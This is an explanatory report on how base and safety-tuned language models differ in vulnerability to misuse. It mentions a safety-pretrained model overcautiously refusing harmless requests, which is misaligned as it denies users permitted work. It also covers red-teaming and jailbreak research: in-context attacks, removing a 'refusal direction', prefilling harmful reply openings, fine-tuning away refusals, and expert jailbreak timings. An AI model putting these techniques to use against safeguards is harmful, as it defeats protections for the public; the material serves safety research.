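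Relevance and detail are better guides to misuse, and the main finding holds for both. For all five models, the base version with demonstrations outscored the chat version fine-tuned for misuse. Model size made little difference to the averages, with the three LLaMA2 models scoring 4.30, 4.15 and 4.20 when given demonstrations. A developer therefore can't count on a base model's poor instruction-following as a safeguard, which is the assumption Wang and colleagues set out to challenge.

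They go further and claim that almost anyone could carry out such an attack. Copying finished demonstrations takes little skill, but the experiment used demonstrations that researchers had crafted, so it doesn't show what a beginner could do alone.

The study also does not show that base models are easier to attack than ordinary tuned models. It did not include a chat model with its refusals intact, and the researchers tried only one way of fine-tuning for misuse, which may not have been the most effective. The scores, including a factuality score of 4.70 for answers about malware and fraud, are GPT-4's ratings of another model's text. People approved of 87.5% of GPT-4's explanations after the researchers refined the scoring instructions, but that approval does not replace a specialist's check of whether the information would work.

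The models are also old. LLaMA2 dates from 2023, and a current base model may give more knowledgeable answers with less help. Recent safety research still tends to rank base models as the least safe. For example, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025), which studies models trained to use search engines, compares tuned models and plots their base versions as a lower bound on safety. But it measures refusals and the safety of answers and search queries, not whether a harmful answer would be useful to the person asking.

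### A prompted base model under automated attack

Some harmful output, such as insults, requires neither expertise nor accuracy, so an attacker who wants offensive text from a base model only has to get the right kind of reply. In 2022, DeepMind tested how easy this was with Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters, using a handwritten prompt to make it act as a chatbot without further training.

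In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher, the model behind the chatbot, to write half a million questions that could start a conversation. The chatbot answered each one, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive remarks in dialogue classified 3.7% of the answers, or 18,444, as offensive. Only 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive, so the method found failures mostly by making many attempts.

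The researchers then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that led to replies the classifier labeled offensive. The rate of such replies rose to over 40%, roughly eleven times the earlier rate, even though the chatbot had not changed. Reporting only the first figure would have made this prompted base model look fairly safe.

The higher figure comes from a run in which 78% of the attacker's questions contained the same word, so the attacker had mostly learned to repeat one productive line of questioning. Training also penalized the attacker for drifting too far from its original way of writing. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and as effective as those that paid human attackers had written for an earlier study.

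The classifier also supplied both the reward and the final score, so some of the increase could come from questions whose answers it wrongly labelled as offensive. The harmlessness score for Anthropic's RLHF models had a similar weakness.

Perez and colleagues also generated whole conversations and found that one offensive reply made further offensive replies more likely. We would expect this from a model that continues text. The opening prompt describes a well-behaved chatbot, but each rude reply is further evidence that the document is a different sort of conversation, and the next prediction reflects that evidence. A base model has no training that would bring it back to the character in the prompt.

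The experiment didn't include a tuned version of Gopher, so it can't show how much tuning would have helped. But the polite prompt, like Anthropic's 14 example conversations, gave little protection from a persistent attacker.

### When obedience helps the attacker

InstructGPT shows how tuning can make harmful output easier to get. Its developers prioritized helpfulness during training and left the question of when to refuse for later work, so it was close to a helpful-only model. GPT-3 had responded to the question about petty theft with four more questions, but InstructGPT answered it. Ouyang and colleagues call this tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models.

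The models continued 5,000 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, chosen to range evenly from harmless to very toxic. They continued each opening with no instruction, with an instruction to be respectful, and with an instruction to be biased. The Perspective API, an automatic tool, scored the toxicity of the results, with higher scores meaning more toxic text.

| Instruction | GPT-3 (base) | After supervised tuning | InstructGPT |
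|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, InstructGPT and the base model GPT-3 were almost equally toxic. InstructGPT became less toxic when told to be respectful and much more toxic when told to be biased, while GPT-3 hardly changed. The gap between the highest and lowest toxicity scores was 0.204 for InstructGPT and 0.054 for GPT-3, so tuning had made the model about four times as responsive to instructions, in both directions.

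The same test could support different conclusions about which model is safer, depending on the instruction. A red team that used only the plain text openings would find no difference between the models, while one that took the obvious step of asking for biased text would find that tuning had made the model worse.

The increase did not appear at every training stage or model size. The version with supervised tuning alone was slightly less toxic than GPT-3 even when told to be biased. It may not have been safer in any useful sense, because people rated its text as the worst at continuing the openings, which the researchers think could mean that its replies were very short or degenerate. Among the smaller models told to be biased, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3 at 1.3 billion parameters (0.263 and 0.250) but much more toxic at 6 billion (0.512 and 0.261). Human raters confirmed the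 results for no instruction and for respectful text but did not rate the biased condition, so that result depends on the automatic tool.

Refusal training doesn't completely remove the weakness. Ganguli and colleagues exploited the helpfulness of Anthropic's RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, and it produced harmful and offensive text in that role. They found this in informal tests and didn't report a success rate or a comparison with the plain model.

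A base model would probably continue a villain's lines as readily as a tuned model, since fiction and forum arguments are full of them. But it takes more work, because the attacker has to write enough of the scene to make the character's next line the likely continuation, whereas a tuned model can fill in the scene from a short request. Role-play also makes the two aims of Anthropic's training, helpfulness and harmlessness, conflict, since going along with a game is normally helpful.

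The figures from An and colleagues give a rough idea of how much refusal training has to achieve to make up for this obedience. Raters accepted 5% of the untuned Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 99% of its replies after instruction tuning. Suppose those rates also applied to harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. The tuned model would then be harder to misuse than the base model, for someone who asks directly, only if it refused more than

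1 − 0.05 / 0.99 ≈ 95%

of harmful requests. If an attacker could use good examples to get acceptable answers from the base model 80% of the time (an invented figure), the tuned model would need to refuse only about 19% of requests to be the harder one, provided that the attacker had no better way of getting past its refusals than asking again.

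## Where refusals come from and what tuning inherits

Base models refuse harmful requests even without safety training, though less often and less predictably than tuned models. Tuning builds on what a model learned in pretraining, and a tuned model's weak points depend heavily on its base model.

### Refusals without refusal training

In 2024, interpretability researchers put the same 100 harmful requests to three base models, Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion), and to a chat version of each. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models 90%.

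The researchers gave the base models each request in a simple dialogue layout with a space for the assistant's reply. LLaMA 1's chat version normally begins with a short description of a polite assistant, but the researchers left it out because it might have shown the base model how to behave.

Results from three small models can't establish a refusal rate for base models in general. The test counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase like "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so it missed refusals worded differently and did not distinguish "I won't" from "I don't know how". The researchers checked some of the replies by reading them, but they warn against relying on the exact rates because small changes to a prompt can considerably alter a base model's output.

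Later measurements confirm that base models refuse, though at widely varying rates. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among base models, Llama-3-8B refused 48% of harmful queries, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%.

In an informal check, Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant" around each request. The rate rose to 100% when the prompt began with an introduction describing a chat between a curious user and a helpful, polite AI assistant. The introduction didn't mention harm or refusal, but a polite assistant is likely to refuse a harmful request. Many of Pythia's refusals were "incompetent", meaning it replied that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help.

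This complicates the comparison between base and tuned models. The invented example in the first section assumed that a base model refuses only one in ten of the requests it engages with. A recent base model in an assistant-style layout may refuse far more, which would make it harder to attack with direct questions. But the attacker chooses the layout and can weaken this protection, without changing the model, by using text that makes a refusal less likely.

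### The refusal direction

Researchers can also look for refusal inside a model. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) compares these points for harmful and harmless requests:

refusal direction = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests.

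The chat models in that study refused nearly all harmful requests. When the researchers removed this one direction from the activations, the models refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests.

The 2024 experiment on base models tested two directions on each base model, one extracted from that model and one from its chat version. Adding either direction raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests to above 88%. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, removing the direction almost eliminated refusals. Tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these two models already had.

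LLaMA 1 behaved differently. Its base version refused about half the requests in short, blunt sentences, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a possible reason. It compares the directions behind 11 categories of refusal and finds that those for safety refusals are more similar to each other than to those for refusals due to inability or an unclear request. If the base model mostly refused by claiming to be incapable, a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests might miss much of what produced its refusals.

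Evidence from OLMo, a family of models with openly released training stages, suggests that tuning builds more of the refusal mechanism. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared the refusal directions of the base and tuned versions of OLMo-3 using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.155, while 95% of comparable random directions scored below 0.070. This is above chance but far below 1, so the base model had only a weak precursor of the tuned model's refusal direction.

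By contrast, OLMo-3's representation of moral content was almost fully formed by the end of pretraining. Supervised tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees (a cosine of 0.757) without rebuilding it. The tuned model thus inherited most of its ability to recognise moral content, but tuning created most of the mechanism that makes it refuse harmful requests. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) also links refusal to tuning. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the activation changes caused by training on the first words of refusals partly account for the refusal direction.

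Yu and colleagues favor the view that tuned models inherit refusals from their base models. In three base models, they found small sets of neurons, less than 1% of the total, that produce refusals. With these neurons switched off, the models complied with 88–91% of harmful requests, up from 33–48%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

However, the search rewarded selections that refused on their own and left the rest of the model compliant, so it was designed to find this split. Separate searches of the same Llama-3-8B checkpoint also found selections that overlapped by only 26%. The result is good evidence that something in these base models causes refusals, but it doesn't identify a single refusal mechanism that tuning later uses.

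Both sides may be right about the models they studied. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, where the refusal direction carried over best, came out after ChatGPT, and outsiders can't inspect their pretraining data. They may have learned from some of that data to refuse the way a tuned assistant does.

### Why a model that predicts text would refuse

Base models may refuse because newer pretraining data includes chatbot transcripts that contain refusals. The refusals of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 often sounded like a chatbot's, which supports this explanation. But LLaMA 1's web data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Pythia was trained on the Pile, a text collection from 2020. Both models also refused, so transcripts can't be the whole explanation.

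Developers may also have changed the data on purpose. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce unsafe content, which leaves fewer examples of people answering dangerous questions. Qwen2's developers added instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. Qwen 1.5, the version in the 2024 experiment, may have had similar data, but its developers have not published enough detail to tell.

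The simplest explanation is that people often decline requests. Sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that" are common on forums, usually because the writer doesn't know the answer. A base model trained on many of them will sometimes predict one, especially when the text describes a polite helper. This accounts for the blunt and incompetent refusals of LLaMA 1 and Pythia better than the other explanations do.

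Ordinary human text is therefore probably enough to make a base model refuse sometimes, while assistant transcripts and curated data make refusals more frequent and more like a chatbot's. Researchers could test this directly by pretraining the same model with and without the transcripts. Until they do, a tester can't assume that a recent base model is free of safety training, or that a helpful-only model made from it has lost all tendency to refuse.

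### Tuning changes the opening words most

Pretraining also teaches a model how to continue a refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving two base models 330 harmful instructions and writing the first words of each reply themselves. The models finished the replies, and GPT-4 judged whether the results were harmful.

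| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base, harmful replies | Gemma-7B base, harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the tuned versions gave harmful replies 0% and 2.1% of the time. A five-word opening therefore made an untuned model look about as safe as a tuned one. "I apologize" alone worked less well, perhaps because an apology can also come before an answer.

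This gives tuning a shortcut, because making a refusal opening likely is enough for the base model's existing habits to supply the rest. To see whether developers' tuning had taken it, Qi and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of tuned and base models at each position k of a harmful answer y to an instruction x, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Dₖ = Σᵥ p_tuned(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) × log [ p_tuned(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ],

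where the sum runs over every possible next token v. The divergence is zero when the two models make the same prediction. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later on, so a tuned model that is already partway into a harmful answer predicts much the same next words as its base version.

Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, and it explains why attacks often target the start of a reply. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer's opening, the tuned models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. Repeated sampling can exploit the same weakness, because an occasional reply will not begin with a refusal.

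The tuned model's advantage also disappears quickly under further training. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and its predictions changed most at the opening tokens. So the tuned model is much harder to attack than the base model if the attacker can only send messages, but only slightly harder if the attacker can control how the reply begins or retrain the weights.

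The training examples are partly responsible. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) points out that safety data nearly always puts the refusal in the first few words, so models learn to refuse there and struggle to do so later. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because it scores replies the model writes, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

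Labunets connects this habit to the refusal direction. If many training refusals start with the same word, each example pushes the model's activations in a similar way, and refusal ends up concentrated in a few directions. One measure of how spread out the training targets are is

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common first token).

One measure of variety in refusal openings equals 1 if every refusal starts with the same token and 4 if four first tokens are equally common. In experiments with a small OLMo-2 model, training on more varied openings made refusals harder to remove by deleting a single activation direction.

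Safety tuning doesn't have to be shallow. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by training them on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested training in stages, which lowered the probability of unsafe tokens throughout the reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, staged training had an average suppression score of 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard tuning.

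A shallowly tuned model can still detect harm after the first line of its reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies. The models' activations at those markers distinguished harmful text more clearly the further the reply had gone.

Newer products may not open their responses with a refusal. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI trained its o3 model to refuse but trained GPT-5 Thinking to give whatever help it safely can. The findings on refusal openings are mostly based on models from 2023 and 2024 and may not carry over to models trained like GPT-5 Thinking.

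### Safety work during pretraining

If so much of a tuned model's behaviour comes from its base, developers can try to make the base safer, for example by putting refusals into the pretraining text. *Safety Pretraining*, introduced in the first section, rewrote seriously harmful web pages as dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. It often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or jobs, so that refusals appeared in many kinds of conversation. It also found that training only on the safe part of the data increased risk. A model that never sees harmful requests may learn little about how to respond to them.

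*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes another approach, adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text. On a set of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get a model past its refusals), the ordinary base model had an attack success rate of 9.89%. Before any supervised tuning, the rate was 2.92% for the base model trained with reflections and 1.01% for a variant of it.

Safety pretraining can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Beyond Safe Data* gives examples from SafeLM, the model from *Safety Pretraining*. SafeLM declined to write about a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style, calling the style inappropriate, and refused to design an advertisement for diapers.

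A developer can instead filter dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that this gives openly released models safeguards that resist tampering. If filtering works, an attacker who gets past the refusals still gets a poor answer. This would make both the base and tuned versions harder to misuse, whereas refusal training protects only the tuned one. Filtering does little against insults or threats, which require no special knowledge.

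The timing of safety data matters too. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining text. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques. All six then went through the same tuning.

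After supervised tuning, the copies refused at nearly the same rate. Training on general preferences between replies then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy, but by only 24.0 in the safety-text copy. This protection appeared only if the safety text came last, and it nearly disappeared when the 500 million tokens followed about 4 trillion tokens of earlier training. A base model can therefore affect how well refusals survive later tuning even when a test partway through shows no difference.

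### One hundred and fifty models with the same safety training

A developer usually pretrains a large model only once, so outsiders can't tell whether its weaknesses come from the data, the safety training or randomness in that run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by training many small models.

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models with 1 billion parameters. It includes three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes. A recipe is a body of pretraining text with its own sources and filtering. The runs differ in their seed, a number that sets the model's random starting weights and the order of the training text. Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced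 150 tuned models.

They then collected 20 replies from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, about 9.6 million replies in all. A classifier called WildGuard marked which replies were refusals. This gave each model a profile, a list of how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

The researchers compared profiles using correlation, which is 1 if the same prompts are relatively effective against both models, even if one model fails more often overall. Twenty replies give only a rough estimate of a prompt's success rate, so two identical models would still appear to differ. The researchers corrected for this with

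corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of profile A × reliability of profile B),

where a profile's reliability is estimated by comparing one half of the model's replies with the other half. For one set of models from the same pretraining run, the correction raised the correlation from 0.919 to 0.982.

| What two tuned models share | Correlation of their profiles | A prompt that nearly always works on one also does on the other | Best attack template is the same |
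|---|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither data nor pretraining run | 0.779 | 58.7% | not reported |

("Nearly always" means at least nine times in ten, and a template is a fixed wording that an attacker can put around different requests.)

The squared correlation between two models' profiles measures how much of the variation in one the other accounts for. It is about 97% for models with the same base, 66% for models whose bases come from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and only slightly lower, at 61%, when the data also differs. This order was the same in all 25 recipes.

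The template results are noisier. Chang and colleagues tested 91 templates, each on 5 to 24 prompts, so near-ties for first place are likely. Even between models with the same base, the best template differed a third of the time. But larger leads show the same pattern. If one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed in 2.2% of cases on a model with the same base, compared with 25.3% on a model from another run on the same data.

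The data had more influence on how often a model failed than on which prompts it failed on. The recipe explained 49% of the variance in overall failure rates, the pretraining run 32% and the order of the safety examples 19%. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the recipe. Every model was trained on the same safety examples, so the 19% measures only the effect of their order and doesn't show that safety training matters less than pretraining. Better or worse safety data could change the failure rate much more.

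Many jailbreaks that work against one model also work against another. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best against one model and tried them on another model trained on the same data in a different run. The prompts succeeded only about 7% less often than on the original model. The paper's title is therefore accurate but easy to read too much into, since models differ in which jailbreaks work best, but most strong ones carry over.

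### How the base shapes the weaknesses

The study links a tuned model's weaknesses to its base by changing one thing at a time. Shuffling the safety examples while keeping the same base model barely changes the pattern of failures, but applying the same safety training to a new base model, trained on the same data as the first, changes it considerably.

Models tuned from the same base are similar because they share the exact weights that pretraining produced, not just the same seed. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, which kept the starting weights and the order of the text the same, but tiny differences in how the chips carried out the calculations still led to different models. After safety training, models from these repeated runs correlated at 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for separate runs of that recipe than to the 0.985 for models sharing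 a base.

A plausible reason is that safety training covers only a sample of harmful requests, and the base model determines how refusal generalizes to others. For example, the model from one run might represent a harmful request hidden in a story much as it represents the same request asked directly, while the model from another run might represent it more like ordinary fiction. Training both models to refuse direct requests would then make the first more likely than the second to refuse the story version. Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

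Their work on refusal directions is consistent with this. In the tuned models they examined, the directions from different pretraining runs were almost unrelated, with cosines between −0.019 and 0.032. But after the researchers rotated one model's activations to align with another's, a direction taken from one model had on average 90% of the effect of the other model's own direction. The runs seem to have produced a similar mechanism in different internal coordinates.

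The researchers compared only tuned models with each other, so the study does not show that a base model and its tuned version fail on the same prompts. The tuned version might refuse a prompt that draws harmful text from the base model.

WildGuard missed many refusals when scoring replies, and checking its labels lowered the estimated average failure rate from 53% to 28%. If it made the same mistakes on nearly identical replies, it would exaggerate how alike two models with the same base are. To test this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies without knowing which model wrote them. Sharing a base still raised the correlation, by 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with WildGuard's. The 95% interval for the 0.156 figure is 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. A reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker, particularly when it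 comes from such a small model.

### From small models to large ones

The result held at three model sizes and when the safety data changed. With the recipe the researchers tested most, sharing a base raised the correlation by 0.204 among models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Sharing a base had about the same effect when the researchers used different safety examples in supervised tuning.

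But this range covers less than a sevenfold increase in size, and the largest commercial models are far bigger. The three figures show no clear trend to extrapolate. Large models are also trained on many times more than the 100 billion tokens used here, and separate runs might represent requests more similarly with more training. Lu and colleagues found that the effect of a small batch of text nearly vanished after trillions of tokens, which shows that at least one influence of pretraining can fade with scale. But their result concerns a change of data within a single run, so we can infer little from it about differences between runs.

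For safety training, Chang and colleagues used supervised tuning followed by one round of preference training, whereas commercial developers often add reinforcement learning and further rounds of red-teaming. These extra steps might remove the weaknesses inherited from the base model, or they might leave a smaller set that is just as specific to it.

Repeating the experiment at scale would take a lot of computing. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, differing only in their random starting weights, and used about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours on each. Giving such models the same safety training would at least show whether the gap between 0.984 and 0.811 narrows at seven times the size.

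## What skill and time add

The weaknesses that a tuned model inherits from its base matter only if someone finds them, and attackers differ in how well and how quickly they can. An attacker skilled with either base or tuned models may have little or no success with the other kind. Nearly all measurements of attackers' skill and time come from tuned models, so most claims about skilled attacks on base models are inferences.

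### Three different skills

An attacker needs the skill to write text that a useful answer would naturally follow if the model is a base model, or to find a version of the request that the model won't refuse if it is tuned. In both cases, the attacker must also understand the subject well enough to tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one.

A tester can be very good at attacking chatbots, prompting base models or judging technical answers, and poor at the other two. Suppose a professional who has spent years attacking chatbots tests the base and tuned versions of a model. This person is used to persuading an assistant, but the base model may continue the persuasive message instead of replying, so the professional reports that the base model is harder. Someone with long experience of base models might report the opposite, because a few worked examples get the base model to answer, while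 the tuned model detects their purpose and refuses. Both describe what happened accurately, but each result depends on how well the tester's experience suits the model. A chemist new to language models might struggle with both versions, yet be the only one of the three to notice that the answers were wrong.

This example is an inference from how the two kinds of model work, not an experimental result. The 2022 crowdworkers differed in skill, but the published analysis of their attacks did not test this inference.

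Evaluators can choose testers to suit the threat. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) recommends that tests about inexperienced attackers use prompts that reflect their inexperience, perhaps taken from recordings of such people using AI. The institute favours more specialised elicitation when the concern is a motivated attacker with plenty of resources. Testing a base model only with chatbot experts fits neither case well.

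### Experienced people against strong defences

A comparison between people and automated attacks gives the clearest evidence that the choice of attacker matters. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defenses for Meta's tuned model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The vast majority of the human attackers had red-teamed at least three leading language models before release. They used a chat window, could not see inside the model and had up to 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

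If the first attacker succeeded only partly, a second started from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected the result, a third did the same. GPT-4o then checked the attacks the reviewers had approved. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks, two of which used the model's weights, and counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded.

| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | Human attackers | Average time of a successful human attack |
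|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 0% (see below) | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

RR and CYGNET alter the model's internal activations, and LAT trains the model against attacks on those activations. DERTA, the method from *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, trains a model to refuse later in a reply as well as at the start, but it had already failed against the automated attacks. CYGNET is a commercial system, and its 0% comes from its developers' own tests with three of the six attacks, so it isn't directly comparable with the human figure.

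CYGNET and RR are two versions of one model. CYGNET looked stronger under the automated attacks, but people broke it more often than RR. Changing the attacker could also reverse the ranking of a base model and its tuned version, and the risk is probably larger there because those two differ more than two defended chatbots do.

The gap between human and automated attacks reflects more than skill, however. People could hold a conversation, while every automated attack had to succeed in one message. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn. For this reason, Li and colleagues warn against comparing the figures one to one. They also had no group of beginners. A novice with 30 minutes and several turns might have beaten the automated attacks too, though presumably less often.

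The same attackers found biology much harder. In a separate experiment, they faced a model that had undergone unlearning, in this case training meant to remove knowledge that could help someone misuse biology. Few had studied the subject, and they struggled to succeed within 30 minutes. The researchers removed the time limit and ended the experiment after a total of 240 hours of work. The attackers' success rate on 43 questions was lower than against any of the four HarmBench defences, but 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the automated attacks combined.

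Li and colleagues suspect that attackers need specialist experience to recover such technical knowledge. That fits the idea that skill at getting past refusals is separate from knowledge of a subject. But the unlearning may also have removed some of the knowledge. Having biologists attack the same model would help separate these explanations.

### Measuring difficulty in hours

In the table, people succeeded least often against RR, yet their successful attacks on it took less time than those on LAT or CYGNET. The average time leaves out every request that nobody broke within the limit. A defence can therefore look quick to beat because only the easy requests count towards its average. Including the failures gives a better measure:

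time per success = (time spent on successes + time spent on failures) / number of successes.

If every failure took one person the full 30 minutes, RR cost about 42 minutes per success, CYGNET 29, LAT 27 and DERTA 17. The order now matches the success rates. (The calculation ignores the extra time of second and third attackers, so the true costs were probably higher.)

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta, 2023) used a similar measure. It defined a model's robustness as the average number of prompts per person per hour that led the model to break the rules. Over several rounds of red-teaming and further training, the figure for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45, or from one violation every 33 minutes to one every 2 hours and 13 minutes.

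Counting violations per person-hour shows how much work an attack takes, which a success rate does not. It could also put base and tuned models on a common scale, since an hour spent writing example dialogue for a base model counts the same as an hour spent looking for a way past a tuned model's refusals. But the result still depends on who is attacking. The measure also counts ten variations on one insult as ten violations, so an attacker with a productive template can make a model look very weak after finding only one weakness.

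In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute measured how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests to one system. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes and used a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The report doesn't identify the systems or say that one replaced the other, so the comparison doesn't show a single developer's progress.

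A universal jailbreak has to be developed only once, and applying it to each new request takes little time. If an expert needs 7 hours to develop one and a minute to apply it to each request, 100 requests take a little over 5 minutes each on average. Someone who copies the finished attack needs only a minute per request. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than its expert to develop a similar attack, but a novice who could find the public weakness in the first system would not have had to develop anything. Likewise, a novice with ready-made demonstrations for a base model would not have to write them.

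The time an expert needs to jailbreak a model also varies with the subject. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that a single model took about 5 hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Reporting one figure per model would hide this thirtyfold difference. Developers can add monitors aimed at one subject, and the institute suggests that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend without blocking legitimate work.

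In a more recent test, the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported in 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. Comparing six hours on cyber requests with seven on biological ones can't show whether safeguards are getting better or worse.

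Newer models are not always harder to attack. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that resistance to jailbreaks got worse and that it adjusted both models' refusals in response. Davies found that general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributes improvements in resistance to developers' effort and investment.

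Money is another way to measure effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who spent more might still break those two, so the result gives only a minimum cost.

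These measurements all come from tuned models, many with filters and monitors around them, so they don't show how long an expert would need with a base model. The closest figure comes from two OpenAI researchers, who each spent an hour finding a good GPT-3 prompt for ordinary instructions. For harmful requests, an expert would probably spend less time on refusals than with a tuned model and more on framing, sampling and checking. Checking could take the longest for technical subjects.

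### What repeated attempts change

In the invented example in the first section, a direct request succeeded 2.7% of the time on the base model and 3.9% on the tuned one, so both looked fairly safe. If attempts are independent, the formula given there, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, puts the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at about 42% for the base model and 55% for the tuned one.

But the attacker still has to recognise the good answer. In the same example, the base model complies on 27% of attempts, but only one in ten of those answers is good enough to matter. The tuned model complies on 4.9% of attempts, and eight in ten of those answers are good enough. The next table shows the results after 20 attempts, depending on who chooses among the answers.

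| Who judges the 20 outputs | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist who recognises any good answer | 42% | 55% |
| A non-specialist who picks one compliant answer at random | 10% | 51% |
| A judge who counts any compliant answer as a success | 99.8% | 63% |

Without subject knowledge, the attacker's chance of getting a good answer falls by three-quarters on the base model but hardly at all on the tuned one. Repeated sampling produces both right and wrong answers, so it helps little if the attacker can't tell them apart. A red team of non-specialists could easily measure the last row of the table while believing it had measured the second, and would report the base model as by far the easier one to misuse.

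Too few attempts cause the opposite problem. The UK AI Security Institute said in 2024 that its expert red-teamers usually tested each scenario only once because the work takes so much human effort. At the rates above, one attempt would nearly always miss the failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, a tester would need 76 independent attempts on the tuned model and 110 on the base model.

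Real attempts are not independent, though, and the formula can overstate or understate the risk. It overstates the risk when some requests are much harder than others, as in the first section's 4% example. If half the requests to the tuned model succeeded on 0.5% of attempts and the other half on 7.3%, the average would still be 3.9%, but at least one of 20 attempts would succeed for about 44% of requests, not the 55% the formula gives.

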